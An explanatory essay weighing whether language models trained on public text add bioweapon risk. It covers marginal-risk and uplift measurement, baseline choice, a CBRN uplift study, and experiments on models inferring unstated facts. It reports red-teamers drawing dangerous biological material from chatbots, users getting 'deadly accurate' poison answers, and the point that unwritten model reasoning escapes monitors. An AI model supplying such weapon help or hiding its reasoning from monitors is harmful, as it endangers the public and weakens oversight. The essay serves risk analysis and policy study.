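# Is Public Training Text a Distinct Source of AI Risk That Calls for New Regulation?

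## The argument that public text adds no new danger

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Developers train these models mostly on text that anyone could read, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Since about 2023, people who work on AI policy have disagreed about what this means for public safety. Some argue that a model trained on public text gives a would-be attacker only information he could have looked up, so governments have no reason to write new rules for it. Others answer that scattered knowledge is hard to find, understand and apply, and that a model makes this easier. Most of the dispute is about biological weapons, because in the worst case they could kill millions of people.

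### How text becomes a model

A model learns from text called its training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software splits the corpus into short fragments called tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software scores the prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a worse score of 4.6. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have lowered the score. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and common ways of explaining things, because these help predict the next token.

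After pretraining, a model runs on its weights, without the training text. The weights take up far less space than that text, so they cannot hold all of it word for word, though models do reproduce passages that appeared often.

A newly pretrained model continues text but answers questions poorly, so developers train it further. They give it worked examples of good answers, many of them from paid specialists or other models, then have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that people approve or that pass automatic checks. They also train it to refuse some requests. Finally, they give it tools, such as web search and the ability to run code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that he expects "powerful AI" to have every interface available to a person working remotely, including mouse and keyboard control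 and internet access.

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Its developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so the developer can filter requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. According to slides hosted by the California State Assembly, developers have repeatedly patched closed models after testers drew dangerous material out of them, but no one can patch open-weight models in the same way. The slides also describe open-weight models as less capable "for the moment".

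### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five numbered premises, the fourth of which should follow from those before it:

1. The corpus is public.
2. A model can give back only what its corpus holds.
3. Would-be attackers can already read what the corpus holds.
4. So the model adds no risk.
5. Only added risk justifies new rules.

The conclusion is that models need no new rules. Premise 5 is a claim about policy, and a person could accept it while rejecting all the earlier premises. The inference to premise 4 holds only if "can already read" means something like "can find, understand and use about as easily without the model". Otherwise, a model could add risk without containing any new facts. Much of the disagreement is about what "can already read" means.

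Hardly anyone states all five premises. The newsletter essay *AI Biorisk*, from early 2024, has the clearest version of premise 2. Its author wrote that because developers train LLMs on internet data, "we shouldn't expect an LLM on its own to generate scientific insights" that nobody had before. The words "on its own" matter because the same essay describes LLMs that ran experiments in automated laboratories. The author also accepted that AI can speed up steps in making a weapon, but doubted that it could radically simplify the whole process, which takes equipment, experimentation and practical skill.

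Much of *AI Biorisk* concerns enforcement. Biological datasets, model designs and training software are free online, and one model for designing genetic sequences cost about $1,000 in rented computing to train. The essay argued that a government could keep such things from a determined attacker only by removing them from the internet entirely, and that a fine would do little to deter such an attacker. It therefore proposed controls on physical steps: export rules for DNA-synthesis machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks at data centres and remote-controlled laboratories. This is a separate objection to regulating models, and it would stand even if premise 4 were false.

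The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument to policymakers in April 2024. Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* recalled the warnings of the year before, when some experts had wanted to ban open-source LLMs and some legislators had wanted a federal AI agency. According to ITIF, experts had since concluded that LLMs "do not introduce a new set of capabilities or significantly enhance existing ones". ITIF added that describing chatbots as gatekeepers of dangerous information overstated how hard that information was to obtain. It preferred to strengthen biosecurity policies that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. ITIF set no time limit on its advice against early regulation, although the sentence it quoted from the research institute RAND covered only the "current generation" of models, meaning those of early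 2024 at the latest.

*Propaganda or Science?*, a long pseudonymous essay of late 2023, is more careful, and sets two tests for anyone who wants to ban open-weight models over bioterrorism. They must show that a model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere (the "Principle of Substitution"). Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing if an encyclopedia explains it too. They must also show that missing information is a serious obstacle (the "Blocker Principle"). The main obstacle to an atomic bomb is refined uranium, so governments control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, the author reasoned, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

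People can face different obstacles, which that arithmetic ignores by adding them into one total for everybody. Someone who already has a laboratory and lacks one piece of know-how needs only that piece.

The essay's author traced the biology citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Many of the citations led back to one experiment, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. No comparison group did the same with a search engine. A later study by some of the same researchers used an open-weight model with extra training on published virology papers, and again had no search-only group. The author objected that the researchers blamed the model for what was in the papers, when nobody blames a search index for what it finds.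 The author also argued that if Google had first appeared in 2020, researchers could have issued the same warning about web search, almost word for word.

None of this proves premises 3 or 4, and the essay does not claim that it does. It puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban and concludes that they had not met it. It even counts Anthropic's warnings, which rested on unpublished tests, as "more than zero evidence".

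AI companies used part of this reasoning in April 2026, after the New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from biosecurity experts whom AI companies had enlisted to test their products. The Star reprinted the Times article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shared chats in which Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock. Google's spokesperson replied that the company's biologists had found the information publicly available and not harmful. Police in India had arrested a physician whom they accused of preparing a poison attack, and an investigator said the physician had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that, based on public reports, he had sought information already accessible online.

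Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, argued instead that a chatbot's answer can sound plausible and still fall far short of "what they'd need to act". Her point is closer to the Blocker Principle because it would hold for secret text as well as public text.

No company in the article said that governments should leave models alone, and each described its own safeguards. OpenAI had gone further the year before, when Fortune (2025) reported that it expected some coming models to reach its high-risk class and worried that without safeguards they would soon be capable of "novice uplift", meaning real help to people with little scientific training. A company can consistently say that one conversation was harmless because the information in it was public, and also that the model behind it is dangerous. The fact that the information is public therefore does not settle much about the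 model.

### The opposing case

Opponents dispute several parts of the argument. *Propaganda or Science?* quotes Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress that certain steps toward a biological attack involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". He said that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and that models might fill in all of them within two or three years. If he was right, either premise 2 is false or the corpus contains more than a search finds. Anthropic has since written that advanced models may serve as a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge about implementation". Tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people learn by doing and seldom write down in full.

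Another reply accepts that every fact is public but denies that this is the right test. One of the researchers behind the study with the virology papers made it in the comments on *Propaganda or Science?*. The researcher conceded that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one it did not show that the open models of 2023 raised the risk. But the researcher said the main objection "completely misses the mark for why LLMs are useful". People value them because "they're basically cheap domain experts", not as stores of facts. A newcomer to a laboratory more often needs to know which method will show whether yesterday's step worked than how to hold a pipette, and until now that took a senior colleague. The researcher then asked whether the sceptics would also bet that LLMs will have roughly no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. Sceptics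 who would not take that bet have to explain why weapons research is different.

The essay's author answered that such questions are innocent in themselves, and estimated that a user could phrase more than 80% of them innocently and get an answer from a closed model. Rules against weapons advice would then miss most of the help, and rules broad enough to catch it would stop models from teaching biology at all. The researcher wanted neither outcome, and favoured identity checks and safeguards on hosted models. The study had proposed compulsory insurance against catastrophes, which the essay's author regarded as in effect a ban on open models.

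Another commenter, who supports open-source AI, thought the argument that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was bound to fail because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything. Paper and electric light are also useful to weapons makers, and nobody bans them. The commenter would change their mind given evidence that AI helps *more* with bioweapons than with things in general. Someone else proposed comparing how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Both tests revise premise 5, because under either one, some added risk would be acceptable. They are also hard to apply in biology, where the two kinds of help overlap. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) relays a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

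David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, told the Times that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This is relevant to premise 3 because a reader in a library has to know what to look for. In the same article, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could follow a chatbot's instructions, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He was worried about experienced people using AI.

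### The investigation of July 2026

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The requests dated from the summer of 2025, and OpenAI said most concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some answers were written at a high-school level. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement.

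The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had flagged its GPT-5 model as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn, and that executives reportedly told staff that too many refusals would hinder health researchers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that other companies' chatbots received similar requests and that US law does not generally require companies to report them. According to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills that would require such reports.

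Both sides can use these findings. They fit the "cheap domain expert" reply, which predicts accurate, patient instruction for beginners. But the accounts of the investigation describe no check on what the same people could have found with a search engine, which is the comparison the Principle of Substitution requires. These people's intentions are also unclear. The Romanian report *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* repeats the Journal's caution that some may only have been testing the chatbots' limits. Pearl thought that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He gave the example of Boko Haram fighters who reportedly took a chatbot's advice on modifying motorcycles for jumps, which a good book on off-road riding would probably have given them too. He worried more that today's frontier abilities might appear in open-weight models within perhaps two years, with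 the refusals removed. The Decoder called it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

By contrast, the users in the cases that Anthropic disclosed that September were all scientists. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five instances of worrying biological research with Claude. Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to.

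### Text, model or service

People who say that "AI" adds risk, or adds none, may mean the text, the trained model or the deployed service. Readers can get a hazardous paper whether or not anyone trains a model on it, and the remedies lie with publishers or whoever assembles the corpus. A trained model's weights may combine and explain information scattered across the corpus, and the remedies concern what developers build and whether they release the weights. The deployed service includes search tools, refusals, monitoring and staff. The Journal's finding that OpenAI banned users without telling the authorities is about the service, and an open-weight model on a private computer has no such service around it. Premises 1 and 3 are about the text. Premise 4 is about the model, though people usually extend it to the service without saying so.

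The later sections test the premises as follows.

| Section | Premise | Question |
|---|---|---|
| How added risk is measured against what is already public | 4 | Added to what? |
| What a model does with public text that the text cannot do alone | 2 and 3 | Is output limited to what a reader could find? |
| What trials and observed use have found | 4 | Do people do better with a model? |
| What happens when hazardous text is removed from training | 1 and 2 | Does the ability go when the text goes? |
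| How earlier law treated dangerous knowledge drawn from public sources | 5 | Has public availability ended the matter before? |
| How official reviews have judged the argument | 4 and 5 | Did governments' own experts accept it? |
| How laws and bills exclude information that is already public | 5 | How have legislators written it into law? |
| Rules aimed at the training data itself | 1 and 5 | Is the text the right thing to regulate? |

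## How added risk is measured against what is already public

Premise 4 holds that a model adds no risk, which raises the question of what it would be adding to. Researchers compare the model with a baseline, meaning whatever a person would have without it, such as a search engine, a library or an older model. They call the increase in the person's chance of completing a harmful task "uplift":

uplift = P(success with model and baseline) − P(success with baseline alone)

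Some researchers report a ratio instead, dividing the chance of success with the model by the chance without it. If a person would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and 3% with both a search engine and a model, the uplift is one percentage point and the ratio is 1.5. Ratios mislead when the starting chance is tiny. A model that raises the chance from one in a million to five in a million has a ratio of 5, but it changes almost nothing unless a great many people try. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

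### From one person's chances to expected harm

Uplift describes one person's chances, while a government cares about the total. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, starts from the definition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences. It then treats risk as expected harm. For deliberate attacks, that gives:

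expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

The added risk, which many writers call marginal risk, is this product with the model minus the same product without it. The number of people who try can matter more than the uplift, as these invented figures show:

| Invented figures | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 100 | 300 |
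| Chance that each succeeds | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Expected successes in a year | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The ratio here is only 1.1, so a trial would need a very large sample to detect it, but expected successes more than triple. Of the 2.3 extra successes, 2.2 come from the two hundred newcomers and 0.1 comes from the better odds of the original hundred people.

The newcomers add to the risk attributed to the model only if the model led them to try, perhaps by making the task look feasible. If they would have tried anyway, the model adds 0.3 successes. They might also be less able than the original hundred. A trial cannot settle any of this, because its organisers recruit the participants and assign the task, which fixes the number of attempts in advance.

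Analysts who want to calculate the whole risk have to estimate parts of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without LLMs from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, then adds the models' effect. Its companion on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares a world in which AI gives attackers no significant benefit with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. Full use by every attacker is a generous assumption, but the paper states it openly.

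### Four senses of "public"

A claim that information is already public can mean any of four things:

- **It exists.** Somebody has put it where anyone may read it.
- **People can find it.** A person who needs it can locate it, which includes knowing that there is something to look for.
- **People can understand it.** The person can follow it, and can tell the sound parts from the mistaken ones.
- **People can act on it.** The person has the materials, equipment and skill to make it work.

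The probabilities of the last three steps multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a 50% chance of finding what he needs, a 20% chance of understanding it if he finds it, and a 1% chance of carrying it out if he understands it. His overall chance is 0.1%. A model that raises the first two figures to 90% and 80% raises his overall chance to 0.72%, about seven times as high, without supplying any new facts. But if he had no chance of carrying it out, his overall chance would stay at zero however well the model explained the material.

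The argument therefore needs the last and strongest meaning of "public", but its supporters usually show only the first, that the material exists. Google's biologists, for example, showed only this when they found the contents of worrying Gemini chats in public sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same confusion among researchers. Some show that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others reply that the information is online. Both groups can be right without having measured uplift.

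Sceptics have a better argument at the other end of the list. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note that getting information is an early stage between forming an intention and releasing a living agent. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later stages. If so, better explanations might help very few people. But this argument is another case of the Blocker Principle, which applies whether or not the text is public.

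### The choice of baseline

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the comparison. In this invented example, each row adds the same new model to a different baseline:

| Baseline | Success with baseline alone | Success with the model added | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Search engine | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Search engine and last year's open-weight model | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |
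| Help from a willing expert | 10% | 10.5% | 0.5 points |

If a study tests a model without comparing it to other sources of information, it attributes to the model help that people could have found in a library. Peppin and colleagues make this criticism of the 2023 student experiment. A search engine is the natural baseline for the argument about public text, because it shows what people can do with that text without a model.

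A comparison with a human expert is harder to interpret. A person who already has a virologist's help may gain little from a chatbot, but hardly any would-be attacker has that help. If researchers find that a model teaches about as well as an expert, that result is not reassuring, because the model can then give people expert help they would otherwise lack.

Developers have not agreed on a baseline for measuring added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models, so two companies that both report "no significant uplift" may have used different baselines.

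### When earlier models count as public

The measure of added risk depends on whether earlier open-weight models count as already public. If they do, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1%, each new model adds 0.4 percentage points, and developers accept any increase below 0.5 points. They would accept every release, and after ten releases the chance would be 5%.

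Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass such a test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. It also notes that when many developers each add a little risk, they multiply the rate at which the total increases.

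*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

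There is a reasonable case for measuring a model's risk against what is already public. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one may protect nobody, and safeguards take money and time. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, an industry report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), reserves special attention for models that are "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats cheap, accessible abilities. That framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open weights. The case is strongest when the baseline is made up of open-weight models, since nobody can recall them. A closed model is a poor choice for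 a permanent baseline because its company can withdraw it at any time.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the comparison works even on its own terms. A company seldom knows a rival's abilities and safeguards well enough to compare them. Attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. For harms such as bad medical advice, each additional careless developer exposes more users. The brief also describes a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

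*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to base open-weight release decisions on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues accept the comparison for a single release, but they also warn that small increases in risk compound and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

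The right baseline depends on the decision it informs, which settles much of this dispute. A company deciding whether to withhold one model needs to know what withholding it would change, so its baseline should include other models that attackers can actually obtain. A legislature deciding whether AI models as a class need rules has to compare the world with them to the world without them. The argument about public text concerns the whole class, so anyone making it cannot count one model's output as a public source when judging the risk added by the next. Some legislators have recognised this by requiring a "source other than a foundation model".

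### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues offered the best-known procedure for working out what open-weight models add, and a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, later applied the same idea in its own review. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the threat: the misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
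2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, given those existing risks and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and existing filters may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using models themselves.
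6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper works through two cases. In the first, attackers use models to find flaws in software. Automated tools for this had existed for years, and defenders used them too. As of February 2024, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and they judged the added risk to be low. They stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Step 6 is worth insisting on because readers who know the assumptions can reject the judgement if they fail.

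The second case is the use of image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people, where the researchers found considerable added risk. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but the models removed most of the skill and labour needed. People could adapt an open-weight model to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use it, in some cases on a phone. Victims had already suffered demonstrable harm. The case shows that a model can add risk even when existing tools can produce the same material.

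Kapoor and colleagues then applied their steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. The biosecurity study, which gave an open-weight model extra training on virology papers, neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of added risk. The researchers stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. By the same reasoning, a gap at step 4 does not show that the added risk is zero.

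The framework has limits that its designers acknowledge. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves the choice of baseline open, so two analysts could follow all six steps and still disagree because one compared a model with web search and the other with closed models or a hypothetical alternative.

### The threshold framework of July 2026

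*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns the general idea of added risk into pass-or-fail tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased Amazon model. They avoided a moving baseline by fixing it at public tools, which in practice meant the internet through a traditional search engine.

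The procedure starts by selecting participants with a little relevant education. For biology, that means at least one college course in a suitable life science and no completed degree in the field. The researchers left out complete beginners, who could not use the guidance, and experts, who could already plan an attack. They argued that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but it need not, because they could subtract what a control group of experts did unaided. The exclusion makes more sense as a decision to study novices, and it leaves open Palacios's worry about experienced people.

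The researchers then set the scope by specifying the stages that a written plan must cover, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection, and a minimum scale of 100 casualties. The nuclear exercise went only as far as obtaining and moving material.

They then divide participants into three groups. One plans with only the search engine, another plans with the model from the start, and a crossover group plans without the model on one day and revises with it the next. They measure "generative" uplift, or how much the model helps people create a plan, by comparing people who planned with and without it. They measure "revisionist" uplift, or how much the model helps people improve a plan, by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Subject experts score the plans without knowing which participants had the model.

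Uplift counts as "material" if at least one score passes two tests in both comparisons. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for making many comparisons, and must equal at least 10% of the scoring range. Three further tests look only at work done with the model. The table gives the results for 527 participants:

| Test | Threshold | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
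|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Both conditions above | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 10% of ratings | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Contains technical instruction | 70% of plans | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of delivery | Historical rate, in brackets | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |

A separate reliability test on mass casualties applied to every domain except nuclear. The framework declares overall uplift only when a model exceeds all the capability thresholds, which happened only in the radiological domain. The results for instruction and material uplift show how much the baseline matters. Experts often judged that the model's teaching met their own standard, yet in three domains its users did not do materially better than people with a search engine.

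Some of the thresholds are questionable. The 10% rule requires a rise of ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9% would not meet it, even though the chance had grown ninefold, and the increase would count only if another score changed enough. The historical rates also differ greatly between domains, so the threshold was far lower for radiological plans than for chemical ones. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift could come from having a second day to think.

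Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were predicting whether people could act on them. Amazon trained the model further to address the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filters, and the revised model stayed below the thresholds in a retest. Such a retest would prove less for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues advise measuring what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights after removing the safeguards.

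## What a model does with public text that the text cannot do alone

Premise 2 is that a model can give back only what its corpus contains. But a useful answer usually takes some work on the text, such as choosing between conflicting accounts, joining facts from different documents or fitting general advice to one person's problem. If the premise means that a model can only repeat what is in some document, several experiments refute it. If it means only that a model's output must somehow follow from its corpus, it may be true, but then premise 3 is doubtful, because people can often read the facts without being able to work out what follows from them.

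### Choosing among conflicting accounts

Suppose a cyclist's chain keeps slipping, and web pages offer ten remedies, of which one will work. If he tries them in random order, he will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a model always ranks the right remedy first or second, with equal chances, he will need 1.5. All ten remedies are public in both cases. The model spares him four failed attempts on average, which saves 40 minutes if each takes ten minutes, but would save four months in work where each failure takes a month.

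Pretraining gives a model some ability to distinguish reliable text from unreliable text. A careful manual and a confused forum post tend to continue differently, so a model that can tell them apart predicts both better. Later training rewards correct answers, which favours the manual. Models can also learn which sources to rely on. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments that trained models on claims from several sources and on examples that confirmed some claims and contradicted others. The models absorbed more from the sources whose claims the examples had confirmed.

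Agreement between documents is a useful sign of truth when people make mistakes independently, because correct accounts match and mistaken ones differ. It misleads when many pages repeat the same myth. A model can also invent a remedy that no page contains, and a beginner may not notice. Better selection is therefore likely to help on average, but it can also leave someone confident in a wrong answer.

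### Joining separate literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published articles can together imply something that nobody knows. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers so sharply that blood stops flowing. One group of articles reported that fish oil helps blood flow more easily. Another described the poor circulation of Raynaud's patients. The two groups did not cite each other, and nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson called such an implication "undiscovered public knowledge".

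If one literature shows that A changes B and another shows that B matters in disease C, it is easy to infer that A might help with C. Bringing the two literatures together is hard because a specialist in one has no particular reason to read the other, and a million articles make about 500 billion pairs, far more than anyone could check. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* describes other ways that published work can contain unnoticed knowledge. One article may refute a hypothesis that people elsewhere still hold, or many weak pieces of evidence may add up to a strong case that nobody has assembled.

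A clinical trial later supported part of Swanson's idea. Researchers at Albany Medical College gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long they could stand cold before an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. At the start, cold triggered attacks in 20 patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease. When the test was repeated later, five of the eleven taking fish oil had no attack, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's but not those whose Raynaud's came with another disease. Swanson had already cited an early report of the trial in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*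 (1989), as confirmation that separate literatures can yield new knowledge.

Swanson's case weakens premise 3, because anyone could read the articles and nobody had drawn the conclusion. Lawyers have met the same problem with compilations of unclassified facts. But Swanson drew the conclusion without a language model, so a model's contribution is speed and breadth. His reading also produced only a hypothesis. A trial in small groups of patients was needed to show that the treatment worked for some and not for others.

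### Inferring a fact that no document states

Each of Swanson's literatures stated its half of the argument explicitly. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact from hints alone. Its motivating case was a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact from a corpus but leaves indirect evidence of it in other documents.

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". That code name stood for Paris, and four others stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third normally decides between them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that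 a close neighbour would not reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Each code name had 5,045 training examples, none of which identified the city.

The researchers then asked the model about the unknown places, without showing it any distances or letting it write out its reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned copies, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. No fine-tuning example mentioned food, so the model must have combined the city it had inferred with what it knew from pretraining.

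When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances into the question itself, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. It had apparently worked out the cities during training, not when it answered. They tried four other kinds of hidden fact as well:

| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A simple arithmetic function | Single inputs and outputs | Models could usually write the function down, but struggled with more complex ones |
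| How biased a coin is | Single tosses | Answers were inaccurate, but told a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models |
| Which two functions produced the data | Inputs and outputs with no function names | Better than chance, but poor |
| The values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of them were odd or even | Right values got 80% probability on average |

The ability was unreliable and varied with the wording of the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tried with both, though they could not be sure its size was the reason. They thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They had also built their datasets specifically for these tests, whereas the hints in a real corpus are scattered among irrelevant documents.

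In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B and examined how fine-tuning had changed it. In many cases the change amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. They suggest that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has. On this account, the model learned that "City 50337" was another name for Paris, and everything else it said about Paris came from pretraining. The effect was also fragile, since the model almost never worked out the cities or functions when the researchers fine-tuned every layer, though it could when they fine-tuned only one.

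If that explanation is right, scattered hints should be most useful where the corpus still describes the missing idea in other words. A model whose training text never described the idea might have nothing to connect the hints to. The experiments do not test this, since the models had been trained on text about Paris.

Models also have trouble joining two facts learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They did well when they could write out the steps. They could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one came from pretraining.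 After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for instance, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

Newer models are better at combining facts from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for the older Claude Opus 4. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) warns that researchers often cannot tell for certain whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it.

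These limits matter a good deal to people who monitor models, because they can't inspect reasoning that a model never writes down. The limits matter much less for uplift, because someone who wants help has no reason to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. Even the models in the experiment with invented facts could combine two facts when they reasoned in writing.

### Teaching and troubleshooting

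The cyclist has now tried the most likely fix, and the chain still slips. The web page has no further instructions for him. He needs someone to ask what he did, notice that he adjusted the wrong screw and suggest what to check next. A model can do this at any hour and at whatever level of detail he asks for.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same argument as the "cheap domain experts" reply and adds that using hazardous information once took something like a doctorate. The paper uses this argument to support restricting which of a model's abilities each user can reach, but does not test it. The argument depends on whether models are good at troubleshooting.

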